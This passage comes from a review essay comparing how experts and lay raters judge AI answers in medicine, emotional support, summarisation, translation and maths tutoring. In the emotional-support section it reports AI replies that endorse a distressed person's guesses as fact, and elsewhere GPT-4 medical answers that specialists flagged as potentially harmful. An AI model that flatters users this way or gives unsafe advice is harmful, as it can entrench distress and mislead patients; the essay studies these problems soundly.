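A smaller study, described in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025), found a similar split. Seventeen rheumatology patients rated a chatbot's answers about as highly as physicians' answers for comprehensiveness and readability, but four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's answers lower on both.

The empathy results in the bowel disease study contradict each other. Yan and colleagues write that ChatGPT's answers were inferior to the doctors', but they give averages of 4.06 for ChatGPT and 3.99 for the doctors. They also report that the physicians saw no difference and the patients found the doctors' answers more empathic, so the average over all six raters should favour the doctors. Either the averages or the description must be wrong, so the study does not show which answers the patients found more empathic.

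Patients had helped the doctors write 20 of the handbook's answers, mainly to psychological questions, and these did clearly better than ChatGPT's. The patients' help may explain this, or GPT-3.5 may have been worse at this kind of question.

### Empathy in messages to cancer patients

The sharpest disagreement appears in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 4,257 records of written consultations from 17 Chinese oncologists and had GPT-4 answer the patients' messages. In 2,364 of the records, the patient wanted a symptom or test result explained, which the researchers call patient education. In the other 1,893, the patient wanted help with a treatment decision.

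Two oncologists judged the answers separately and resolved disagreements by consulting a third, more experienced oncologist. Twenty people in treatment for cancer also rated the answers, with two people assigned to each record. Both panels scored empathy on the same five-point scale. The table gives the percentage of answers in each category and the average score, counting "poor" as 1 and "excellent" as 5.

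| Type of message | Raters | Writer | Poor | Fair | Good | Great | Excellent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Oncologists | Physicians | 15.1 | 30.6 | 47.9 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 2.48 |
| Education | Oncologists | GPT-4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 22.5 | 49.7 | 26.5 | 4.01 |
| Education | Patients | Physicians | 2.4 | 13.9 | 22.1 | 34.6 | 27.0 | 3.70 |
| Education | Patients | GPT-4 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 35.6 | 40.7 | 16.1 | 3.64 |
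| Decisions | Oncologists | Physicians | 2.9 | 20.7 | 46.3 | 21.4 | 8.8 | 3.13 |
| Decisions | Oncologists | GPT-4 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 41.2 | 36.0 | 11.3 | 3.43 |
| Decisions | Patients | Physicians | 0.9 | 2.2 | 26.6 | 43.1 | 27.2 | 3.94 |
| Decisions | Patients | GPT-4 | 14.3 | 37.2 | 31.6 | 11.8 | 5.1 | 2.56 |

For treatment decisions, the oncologists rated GPT-4 somewhat more empathic than the physicians, while the patients rated it more than a point less empathic. Bai and colleagues write that the patients consistently favoured the physicians, but for education the patients' averages differ by only 0.06. Patients gave the physicians more top marks than they gave GPT-4, but also more low ones. The oncologists' ratings for education showed a much larger gap, with GPT-4 a point and a half above the physicians.

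Bai and colleagues think length may explain the disagreement. GPT-4 added words of comfort, lifestyle advice and reminders about check-ups. The oncologists may have taken these additions for empathy, while the patients may have struggled to find the part they needed. Bai and colleagues did not ask the patients about this, and other patients have reacted differently to long answers. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients found a model's answers to questions about weight-loss surgery slightly too long and the physicians' too short. They also rated the model's answers as more empathic (4.1 against 3.2).

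Missing context may explain more. The physicians knew many of the patients, while GPT-4 had only what the messages contained. In one case, a patient with a history of breast cancer complained of persistent back pain, and GPT-4 attributed it to a muscle or joint problem. A physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread. An answer that overlooks this possibility may seem uncaring to someone with cancer, even if it is kindly worded. Missing context would fit the larger gap for treatment decisions, where personal history matters more.

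The patients may also have guessed which answers came from a machine, since the researchers removed only disclaimers and advice to see a doctor. To measure how much such a belief matters, Ruben and colleagues showed each of 1,454 American crowd workers one answer to a medical question from Reddit, labeled as written by either a physician or a chatbot. On a five-point scale, chatbot answers scored 3.65 for empathy with the physician label and 3.30 with the chatbot label. Physicians' answers scored 2.58 and 2.33 with the same labels. If the cancer patients reacted the same way, correct guesses could explain the tiny gap in education but only a small part of the gap in treatment decisions.

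The patients' trust did not follow the oncologists' count of errors either. For treatment decisions, the patients found 93.3% of the physicians' answers at least moderately trustworthy, against 50.7% of GPT-4's, although the oncologists found errors in only 2.0% of the physicians' answers and 3.1% of GPT-4's. For education, the patients trusted the two almost equally (77.5% and 77.6%), but the difference in errors was larger, at 4.9% for the physicians and 7.6% for GPT-4. Bai and colleagues report the difference in errors as statistically significant only for treatment decisions, which is hard to reconcile with their own counts.

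### Whether other studies find the same reversal

An earlier study, *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), found no such reversal. GPT-4 answered 100 questions from a German website where physicians answer the public, and 64 patients and 15 specialists rated both sets of answers. For empathy, the patients gave GPT-4 an average of 4.18 and the physicians 2.70. The specialists gave them 4.49 and 3.07, almost the same gap. Both groups also found GPT-4's answers more useful.

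The groups differed on individual answers. For 16 of GPT-4's 100 answers, at least one of the three specialists in the relevant field flagged potential harm. The specialists rated those answers as less useful than the rest (3.93 against 4.59), but the patients' ratings of usefulness and empathy showed no such drop. Armbruster and colleagues conclude that patients cannot recognise dangerous advice on their own. Some of the dangers would be hard for a patient to spot. Spotting one of them required knowing that gallstones larger than 3 centimetres carry a higher risk of cancer.

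However, for 15 of the 16 flagged answers, only one of the three specialists raised the flag. The other two, trained in the same field, either missed the danger or did not think there was one. The specialists who flagged an answer also rated its usefulness, so their lower ratings are hardly independent confirmation. The researchers asked patients whether an answer would have helped, not whether it was correct or harmful. Most patients had to imagine someone else's problem to judge this, and only a trial can show whether advice does help.

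Two reviews have pooled studies of empathy. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, combined four studies and found that AI answers scored about one standard deviation higher than physicians' answers. They did not calculate separate results for clinicians and patients, but noted that both groups favoured AI. Their search ended before the cancer study appeared, and they mistakenly used the bowel disease study's overall quality scores as its empathy scores. This error probably changes the pooled result very little, since AI and physicians scored nearly the same on both measures in that study.

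Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, pooled 13 studies and found a similar advantage of 0.87 standard deviations. They divided the studies by version of GPT and not by type of rater. But they also list the results of individual studies, and three of these report clinicians and patients or other laypeople separately:

| Subject | Clinicians' ratings of empathy | Patients' or laypeople's ratings of empathy |
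|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | ChatGPT higher | ChatGPT higher |
| Skin disease | Physicians higher | Physicians higher, but possibly by chance |
| Lupus, in Chinese | ChatGPT higher by 0.48 points out of 10 | No clear difference (0.18) |
| Lupus, in English | No clear difference (0.13) | ChatGPT higher by 1.32 points |

The two groups did not clearly favour opposite sides in any of these studies. In the lupus study, specialists were the more favourable group in Chinese and patients were in English, which is a reason not to generalise about who is more easily impressed. A more recent study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), also found agreement. Health professionals and laypeople rated explanations written for simulated end-of-life cases in intensive care, and both groups rated physician-revised AI drafts 1.1 points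 higher for empathy than explanations by physicians alone.

The reversal in the cancer study is therefore unusual. That study is also the only one of these to separate requests for an explanation from requests for a decision, and most of the reversal came from the decision requests. Pooling the two types would have hidden this difference, and may have hidden a similar one in the other studies.

### Newer models and medical questions from Reddit

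In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2025 write concise answers to the same 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for medical advice. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The averages were as follows.

| Raters | Scale | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
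|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians | Completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians | Appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Physicians | Logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians | Potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople | Actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople | Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
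| Laypeople | Trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the physicians distinguished between the models, while the laypeople rated them all as comparably good. The laypeople's trustworthiness ratings fit this conclusion, with only 0.15 points between the best model and the worst. But their ratings for actionability, meaning whether the advice gives clear steps to take, differed by 0.71 points, and they ranked the models in the same order as the physicians did for accuracy. For ease of understanding, the laypeople ranked the models in the opposite order.

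The researchers also checked whether physicians and laypeople rated the same answers highly. For ChatGPT-5, laypeople's ratings of ease of understanding correlated negatively with physicians' scores for accuracy (−0.368) and completeness (−0.377), so the answers physicians scored higher tended to be harder for laypeople to follow. A likely reason is that a more complete answer contains more to understand.

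This result is uncertain because its two correlations could be due to chance. The other two models showed no such pattern, with all four correlations between −0.09 and 0.13. Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 correlations, of which about two would pass the usual significance test by chance. Eight passed, so chance is unlikely to explain them all.

Lay trust also had little correlation with physician-rated accuracy for ChatGPT-5 (0.030) and Claude (0.116), but a moderate one for Gemini (0.474). The ratings were too noisy to show that laypeople trust accurate and inaccurate answers alike. The intraclass correlation was 0.49 for the average of the five physicians and 0.50 for the average of the ten laypeople. By the standard formula, that implies about 0.16 for a single physician and 0.09 for a single layperson. With averages this unreliable, the measured correlation between the two groups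 would be about half the true one.

The raters were also not very representative of the people they stood in for. The laypeople had an average age of about 25, and half were studying for a bachelor's degree. Most of the physicians were still in specialist training, in fields that included radiology and anaesthetics. A trainee radiologist is only partly a domain expert on a question like the one posted by a woman with severe gynaecological symptoms.

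### One word with several meanings

Some of these disagreements may come from different definitions of the same word. In the cancer study, both panels rated "completeness", but the oncologists marked an answer down if it left out something clinically significant, while the patients judged whether it dealt with everything the patient had asked. For treatment decisions, the oncologists rated 97.6% of GPT-4's answers as fully complete, and the patients rated 3.4% that way. Suppose a patient asks about a change of drug, the cost and when they can go back to work. An oncologist could rate a reply that covers only the drug as complete, even though it leaves two of the patient's questions unanswered.

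The patients also chose from five levels and the oncologists from three, which may have widened the gap. But the definitions alone could produce a large gap even if neither group made a mistake.

The meaning of "empathy" varies just as much. According to Ruben and colleagues, earlier research found that laypeople tend to define it by the quality of the whole relationship, whereas physicians focus more on their own emotional experience. Questionnaires also differ in what they ask. Armbruster and colleagues asked how "empathetic or friendly" an answer was, so a cheerful tone would raise its score. Yan and colleagues asked whether the answer showed an understanding of the question from the patient's perspective, which a cheerful answer could fail to do. Of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, 14 measured empathy with an unvalidated method.

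Clinicians can apply professional criteria even when they score how understandable an answer is. Liao, Chang and Lai (2024), in *Assessing the Quality of ChatGPT's Dietary Advice for College Students*, asked 30 dietitians to score GPT-3.5's advice for both "readability" and "understandability". Readability meant that the text was easy to read, and the dietitians gave it about 8 out of 10. Understandability required the right depth and specificity and an absence of errors, and its average scores were lower, between 6.2 and 7.4. A student who called the same advice easy to understand would be agreeing with the dietitians' readability score but might seem to contradict their understandability score.

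### Different scales for different raters

Many studies also give each group its own scales. In the Reddit study, the physicians and laypeople had no scale in common. The physicians rated accuracy, for example, while the laypeople rated trustworthiness, so a difference between their results could come from the people or from the question. The choice of scale can also change how the groups compare. The physicians' scores for logical consistency separated the three models by only 0.08 points, less than the laypeople's scores for trustworthiness did. If the researchers had asked the physicians only about logic and the laypeople only about actionability, the laypeople would have looked more discerning.

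Researchers usually choose scales to suit what they think each group knows or cares about. Bai and colleagues asked patients to rate completeness and trustworthiness because they considered these patients' main concerns in online consultations. This makes sense for measuring patient satisfaction, but it assumes part of what a comparison of the two groups should find out, since the study didn't ask patients about safety or oncologists about trust.

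The bowel disease study avoided this problem by giving both groups the same four scales with the same definitions. Although it had only three people in each group, their disagreement over accuracy is therefore better evidence of a real difference between patients and physicians than the larger contrasts in the Reddit study.

No published study appears to have asked dietitians and consumers to rate the same AI answers about food, although dietitians' and clients' criteria differed clearly in the interviews. In *Comparison of Answers between ChatGPT and Human Dieticians to Common Nutrition Questions* (Kirk, van Eijnatten and Camps, 2023), dietitians and other nutrition experts scored the answers, including how comprehensible they were. The twelve raters of GPT-4's food product descriptions in *Integrating Expertise in LLMs* (Szymanski, Wimer and colleagues, 2024) were all dietitians. Liao and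 colleagues did involve 20 students, but only to suggest how a student would put the questions to ChatGPT. Dietitians gave all the ratings of whether the advice was readable and practical for students.

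## Whether lay raters can apply an expert's criterion

When a patient gives a high score to an answer that a specialist marks down, the patient may have missed the fault, or may have noticed it but cared more about something else. A developer can deal with missed faults by training raters or hiring experts. But it would be a mistake to train away a difference in priorities, because it is information about what users want.

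Neither overall scores nor lists of criteria can show whether lay raters don't care about a criterion or haven't thought of it. The clients who wrote nothing about the safety of diets, for example, could fit either description. To find out, researchers have to give lay raters the expert's criterion and ask only whether the answer meets it.

### Nine things a supportive reply can do

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on emotional support. They had GPT-5.6 reply to posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice. It replied to each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend of the writer, and once as the writer's licensed therapist. The researchers worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine behaviours a reply might show, then used factor analysis to sort the nine into three groups of behaviours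 that tend to occur together.

| Group | Behaviour | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | Treats the person's feelings as understandable |
| Soothe | Regulatory containment | Calms the person, for example by saying that nothing has to be solved tonight |
| Soothe | Esteem support | Affirms the person's worth, character or effort |
| Reframe | Cognitive reappraisal | Offers another way to see what happened |
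| Reframe | Psychoeducation | Explains a reaction with general knowledge, such as how lack of sleep magnifies irritation |
| Reframe | Moral discordance | Contradicts the person's view of who is to blame |
| Endorse | Appraisal endorsement | States the person's guess about someone's motives, or about the future, as fact |
| Endorse | Moral concordance | Agrees with the person's view of who is to blame |
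| Endorse | Emotional amplification | Raises the emotional intensity above that of the person's own message |

Suppose someone writes that a friend has cancelled dinner and must have stopped caring. A reply that the hurt makes sense would soothe, and a reply that the friend may have had a bad week would reframe. "They clearly don't respect you", an example from the study's scoring guide, would endorse the writer's interpretation by treating a guess about the friend's motives as fact. A reply can do this even in a warm and measured tone. Chi and colleagues worry that such replies could entrench a distressing belief, but they did not measure the effect on the people who wrote the posts.

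Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme judged 60 of the replies. The lay raters were 94 American adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each lay rater read one post and its three replies, without knowing that an AI system had written the replies. Each reply received about three lay ratings. Both groups marked whether each behaviour was present and, if so, how strong it was. The lay raters used an adapted version of the experts' guide.

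### What the lay raters caught

Both experts marked an Endorse behaviour as present in 30 cases. A case is one behaviour in one reply, so a single reply can supply up to three. A majority of the lay raters also identified the behaviour in 18 of the 30 cases, or 60%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. The table compares this result with those for the other two groups.

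| Group | Share caught when both experts marked it present | Share marked absent when both experts marked it absent |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% |

Chi and colleagues describe endorsement as a blind spot. The 12 misses are striking, since cases that both experts noticed should be among the clearest. But the lay raters caught most of the soothing partly because they were quick to see it, reporting it in 41% of the cases where both experts saw none. Averaging the two columns gives 72.5% for Soothe, 73.5% for Reframe and 73% for Endorse, where guessing would give 50%. By this measure, lay raters recognised the presence or absence of endorsement about as well as they did for the other behaviours, but were less ready to say it was present. Nearly every reply soothes and endorsement is much rarer, so an unsure rater may have chosen the usual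 answer. A company that relied on these raters to screen replies would still let through four in ten of the clearest endorsements.

Agreement between individual raters was much lower for Endorse than for the other groups. In the next table, the figures for pairs of lay raters are intraclass correlations, and the rest are weighted kappas, which give partial credit when two raters choose nearby scores.

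| Raters compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| One lay rater with another | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Lay average with expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (a model judge) with expert average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (a model judge) with expert average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

At 0.08, single lay raters' scores for Endorse are nearly all noise, so a panel would have to average a great many of them.

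The study's main weakness is that the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.40, and with 60 replies it could be as low as 0.04 or as high as 0.64. The lay average agreed with the experts' average about as well (0.41). This comparison favors the lay raters, because averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it still shows how loose the standard was. The fairest comparison for the lay raters' 60% would be the share of one expert's endorsements that the other expert also endorsed, which Chi and colleagues don't report.

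The scoring guide may be part of the problem. Raters first decided whether a reply stated someone's motives as fact, and then rated the strength from 1 to 4. But the guide defines level 1 as no endorsement, where the reply only repeats the person's view and attributes it to them. A rater who follows the first question would mark such a reply "absent", while one who considers the definition of level 1 would mark it "present", as a worked example for the model judges does. Eight of the nine behaviours have a lowest level like this. The ambiguity probably matters most for behaviours that are often absent, such as endorsement.

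### Whether the lay raters would have minded

The lay raters also scored each reply from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Friend-style replies averaged 2.87, therapist-style replies 2.78 and replies without a special instruction 2.73. Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat the friend and therapist styles as equal if they differed by less than half a point, and they differed by 0.09. But in the full set of 8,930 replies, which the two model judges scored, friend-style replies stated a guess as fact more often than therapist-style ones, by 13 percentage points.

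Chi and colleagues take this as evidence that ratings of helpfulness conceal endorsement. But the test is not very sensitive. A difference of 13 points is about four extra replies in 30, so the average would hardly change even if every rater disliked those four. A more informative test would be whether raters who spotted an endorsement gave that reply a lower score. The researchers collected the scores needed to check this but don't report the result. Their study therefore gives good evidence that detection is part of the gap, but very little evidence about priorities.

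The raters were also judging answers to someone else's problem. The person whose friend cancelled dinner may want someone to take their side, and may know from ten years of friendship that the guess is right. Chi and colleagues accept that agreement can be appropriate when someone has been treated unfairly, but neither the experts nor the lay raters could tell from a single post whether that had happened.

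*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three experts with crowd workers on 200 written conversations in which one person shared a problem and another responded. Both groups answered the same 21 questions, which were spread across four collections of conversations. Agreement was higher between experts (median weighted kappa 0.58) than between the crowd and the experts (0.33). The 0.33 comes from the study's full table, but its discussion gives 0.20. The crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

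In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts saw this as dismissing the person's feelings, because it treats one person's trouble as everybody's. One crowd worker agreed, but three others read it as validating the feelings, encouraging the person to say more, and showing understanding.

For six questions, such as how far a reply would make the person feel understood, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had shared their problems. Crowd workers agreed with these ratings more closely (median kappa 0.33) than experts did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that this may only reflect a habit, common to the crowd workers and the people who shared problems, of giving polite, high scores. Even so, the person who shared the problem is the authority on whether they felt understood. The expert is guessing too, so a crowd worker who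 disagrees with the expert is not necessarily wrong.

In one of the four collections, the crowd workers had received an hour of training. Kumar and colleagues conclude that this did not close the gap with the experts, but the results were mixed. On whether a reply explored the person's feelings, the trained workers agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another (0.51 against a median of 0.76). The workers' agreement with the experts was higher than the experts' agreement with one another on whether the reply expressed warmth (0.70 against 0.53) and whether it communicated understanding (0.37 against 0.29). Part of this advantage comes from comparing the workers with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's rating. No untrained workers rated the same conversations, so it is unclear how much the training helped, if at all.

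### News summaries and translations

Researchers who build summarising and translating software met this problem years before chatbots became popular. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) gave three experts and five crowd workers the same instructions for scoring 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. The experts had all written about automatic summarisation. Both groups scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the facts in the article, fluency and relevance. The correlation between the experts' average scores and the crowd workers' was close to zero.

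Three summaries of a story about a guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace illustrate the disagreement. The researchers chose them as examples, so they may not be typical.

| Summary | Consistency: experts | Consistency: crowd | Fluency: experts | Fluency: crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
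| Accurate, but repeats "camera" three times in a row | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The crowd workers barely reacted to the factual error. They did notice the repetition, since they gave that summary their lowest fluency score, but they also marked down its accuracy. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that an overall impression influenced all four scores.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reanalyzes these ratings and measures agreement on each quality with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Experts reached 0.798 on consistency but only 0.398 on relevance, while crowd workers stayed between 0.48 and 0.51 on all four qualities. Agreement between the two groups never exceeded 0.247. The experts' advantage comes partly from the procedure. In their first round, they agreed less than the crowd did (0.41 against 0.49 over all four qualities), and they reached 0.71 only after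 a second round in which they could see one another's scores.

Fabbri and colleagues ranked the systems only by expert scores, so their results don't show whether the crowd would have ranked a different system first. Gillick and Liu's earlier study of news summaries, *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky* (2010), does show this. They paid crowd workers to rate eight systems that experts had already judged, including a simple baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a study of translation, Freitag, Foster and colleagues had crowd workers and professional translators score the same human and machine translations from 0 to 6.

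| Comparison | Crowd's favourite and runner-up | Experts' favourite | Experts' rank for the crowd's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, out of 10 | Baseline (7.06), system A (7.03) | System A (5.16) | Sixth of eight |
| English to German, out of 6 | Human B (5.31), human A (5.20) | Human B (5.16) | First of ten |
| Chinese to English, out of 6 | A machine system (5.11), human A (5.09) | Human A (4.34) | Seventh of ten |

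Crowd workers and professionals picked different winners in two of three comparisons, but in both the crowd's favourite led by at most 0.03 points. The crowd workers were failing to tell the systems apart rather than preferring a worse one. In English to German, their average scores for the ten translations spanned 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals. The professionals' averages were also steadier because three professionals rated each sentence, compared with one crowd worker. A separate group of professionals, who marked every error instead of giving a score, also ranked every human translation above every machine translation.

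Gillick and Liu's comparison is harder to interpret because their crowd workers read two model summaries and never saw the articles. Experts and crowd workers agreed that the baseline had the best language, but only the crowd workers ranked it top for overall quality. Gillick and Liu suggest that readability matters more to amateurs than to experts, or is at least easier for amateurs to identify. The scores are equally consistent with both explanations.

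### Surface features

One explanation comes from *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), in which Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked students to sort textbook problems into groups. Undergraduates grouped problems by the objects in them, such as springs or sloping planes, while doctoral students grouped them by the law needed for the solution, such as the conservation of energy. If lay raters read AI answers as the undergraduates read physics problems, they should do well with criteria about visible features of the wording and badly with criteria about its function.

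Kumar and colleagues' figures fit this quite well. The crowd agreed most with the experts on warmth (0.70), moderately on whether a supporter asked questions (0.51 and 0.43 in two collections), and least on whether the supporter dismissed the person's feelings (0.12). Experts also agreed less with one another about dismissal than about questions, but the difference was far smaller. In the news summaries, a reader can see the repeated word without the article, but can understand the manhole error only by thinking about how a camera came into the story.

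Linguists produced one of the German translations by rewording an existing one as much as they could. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, while crowd workers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to rate.

The emotional-support study fits less well. The lay raters tended to see soothing where the experts saw none, which looks like a response to warm words. But their overall accuracy was the same for all three groups of behaviours, although endorsement in a calm tone should have been the hardest to see. A better test would be whether they caught emotional amplification, which shows in the choice of words, more often than a calmly stated guess, but Chi and colleagues give only the total for the three Endorse behaviours.

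Inattention could produce some of the same results. Gillick and Liu rejected nearly 30% of their crowd workers' submissions, typically because the workers had finished in under 25 seconds. In the emotional-support study, the lay raters each had to make 27 yes-or-no judgments as well as rate strength and helpfulness, so some may have tired of the questions. They had evidently read the replies, though, since they correctly identified the friend, therapist or default version 48% of the time, against 33% by chance.

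### Qualities that use does not reveal

Economists have a different explanation for why buyers miss faults. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni described what they called credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge in normal use even after the purchase. Buyers can see a price before they buy and judge taste when they eat, but they have to take credence qualities on trust. Darby and Karni's example is the removal of an appendix. Patients cannot tell from their recovery whether the appendix was diseased, because they recover either way.

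For example, someone who reads no Chinese can use a fluent mistranslation for years without finding out. Much of the health advice in the earlier comparisons is similar. Someone who feels fine on a poor diet can't compare that with how they would have felt on a better one. More experience as a user would not make someone a better judge of such qualities.

Credence does not explain the crowd workers' scores for news summaries, however, because they had the article on the screen and could have checked every fact. The endorsements were on the page too. Lay raters only had to read a reply to see whether it said that the friend has no respect for the writer, and they still missed many such cases. They could not see whether the statement was true, or whether it would leave the writer worse off a month later. Credence therefore helps explain why people may keep rating such replies as helpful, but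 not why raters who know what to look for overlook them.

A well-written criterion can make a credence quality visible. A shopper can't learn from eating a cereal what it does to their blood sugar over the years, but they can check its label against the dietitian's limit of 20% sugar. The criteria for emotional support require much more judgment, since a rater has to decide when sympathy becomes agreement, and even the two experts often decided differently. The lay raters' 60% is therefore probably a poor guide to how well they would apply the sugar limit.

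## Teachers, students and the judging of AI mathematics tutors

A student stuck on an equation usually wants to finish the exercise, while the teacher wants the student to learn to solve the next one alone. If an AI tutor gives the answer, the student can finish but may not learn to do this. Teachers and students can therefore disagree about the tutor's reply even when both understand exactly what it does.

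### Eight questions about a tutor's reply

The teachers in the interviews wrote criteria for particular questions, for example that a hint should stop after the first step. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) lists eight general dimensions, drawn from research on learning and earlier ways of evaluating tutors. They apply to any reply to a pupil who has just made a mistake in mathematics.

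| Dimension | Question about the reply | Desired label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Does it recognise that the pupil made a mistake? | Yes |
| Mistake location | Does it point accurately to the mistake? | Yes |
| Revealing of the answer | Does it give the final answer, right or wrong? | No |
| Providing guidance | Does it offer correct and relevant help, such as a hint or an explanation? | Yes |
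| Actionability | Is it clear what the pupil should do next? | Yes |
| Coherence | Does it fit logically with what the pupil said? | Yes |
| Tutor tone | Is it encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging |
| Human-likeness | Does it sound natural? | Yes |

Maurya and colleagues used this list to build MRBench, a collection of 192 conversations that stop at a pupil's mistake or confusion, with 1,596 possible replies from human tutors and seven language models. Four people with postgraduate degrees in computer science, rather than teachers or pupils, labelled the replies using criteria from research on teaching. The researchers did not require teaching experience, because they thought anyone who understood middle-school mathematics could judge a reply as a student might.

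Replies from expert human tutors often did not receive the labels that the evaluation treated as desirable. The experts located the mistake in 63% of cases, compared with 84% for GPT-4. But they gave away the answer in only 9% of replies, compared with 47% for GPT-4, and were encouraging in 92%, compared with 38%. The models date from 2024, so the result about human tutors will stay relevant longer. Some tutors missed the mistake, but others may have chosen to let the pupil look for it.

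### Scoring a solution and a hint

Suppose a pupil solving 3x + 6 = 18 adds 6 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, and gets 3x = 24 and x = 8. One tutor replies, "You should have subtracted the 6. That gives 3x = 12, so x = 4." Another replies, "Dealing with the 6 first was a good plan, but check that step again. Which operation undoes adding 6?"

*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) combines the eight labels into one score by giving each dimension a weight. A partly desirable label, such as a neutral tone, earns half the weight, and so does revealing a correct answer. The two replies would score roughly as follows.

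| Dimension | Weight | Solution | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mistake location | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Revealing of the answer | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Providing guidance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Actionability | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Coherence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tutor tone | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Human-likeness | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 4.55 | 3.90 | 4.55 |

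The hint gets full marks, and the solution loses only 0.65 points, mostly for leaving the pupil nothing to do. The solution's score of 3.90 is the median in Petukhova and Kochmar's data, so a reply that does the pupil's work would rank in the middle. Counting the desired labels would separate the two more clearly, because the hint has all eight and the solution has five.

### Which replies people preferred

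Petukhova and Kochmar chose the weights after reading the replies, then checked them against other people's preferences. Four raters compared pairs of MRBench replies and could also call a pair equally good or equally poor. They had master's degrees or higher in computer science or language processing, so this study too lacks teachers' judgments. The raters judged 337 different pairs in total. All four judged 86 of these, and their agreement on those 86 had a kappa of 0.72. On the 22 of those pairs whose weighted scores differed by more than 0.5, as the solution and the hint do, the raters agreed perfectly, and their preferences matched the scores 88% of the time. On the closer pairs, kappa was 0.62.

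After a first round, the raters discussed their choices and agreed on an order of importance:

1. The reply is factually correct, makes sense and doesn't contradict what the pupil said.
2. It identifies and locates the mistake.
3. It helps step by step, with questions or hints that leave the pupil something to do.
4. It addresses the pupil's main misunderstanding.
5. It doesn't reveal the final answer.
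6. It is clear and connects to what the pupil said.

Tone and human-likeness are not on the list. Withholding the answer is only fifth, but it overlaps considerably with the third item, and the raters thought a tutor should give the solution if hints had failed. The order comes from the reasons people gave in a discussion. Petukhova and Kochmar did not use the choices to calculate how much each quality counted.

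Raters sometimes preferred the reply with the lower score. In one example, a pupil who had to work out 6 times 9 + 2 answered 99. One reply reminded the pupil to multiply before adding, and scored 4.55. The other said, "Great try! What was your first step?" and scored 3.30 because it did not locate the mistake, but the raters preferred it. Petukhova and Kochmar explain this by the raters' liking for scaffolding, which is help that leaves the reasoning to the pupil. Another possible reason is that the reminder may correct a mistake the pupil didn't make. A pupil who adds first gets 6 × 11 = 66, so the wrong order alone does not explain 99. Asking about the first step is a good way to find out what the pupil did, yet under these weights the question scores lower than the reply that solves 3x + 6 = 18 for the pupil.

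The researchers also trained small language models to predict the raters' preferences. The best one matched the raters on 74% of 414 pairs (the original 337 and others that follow logically from them), compared with 69% for the best existing model they tested. This lead may be slightly overstated, because the result was one of the two best from 17 mixtures of training data compared on the same pairs. A company could use such a model to train a tutor, but the tutor would learn the preferences of four computer scientists. Petukhova and Kochmar acknowledge that teachers or students might rank the qualities differently.

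### Judgments from people who have taught

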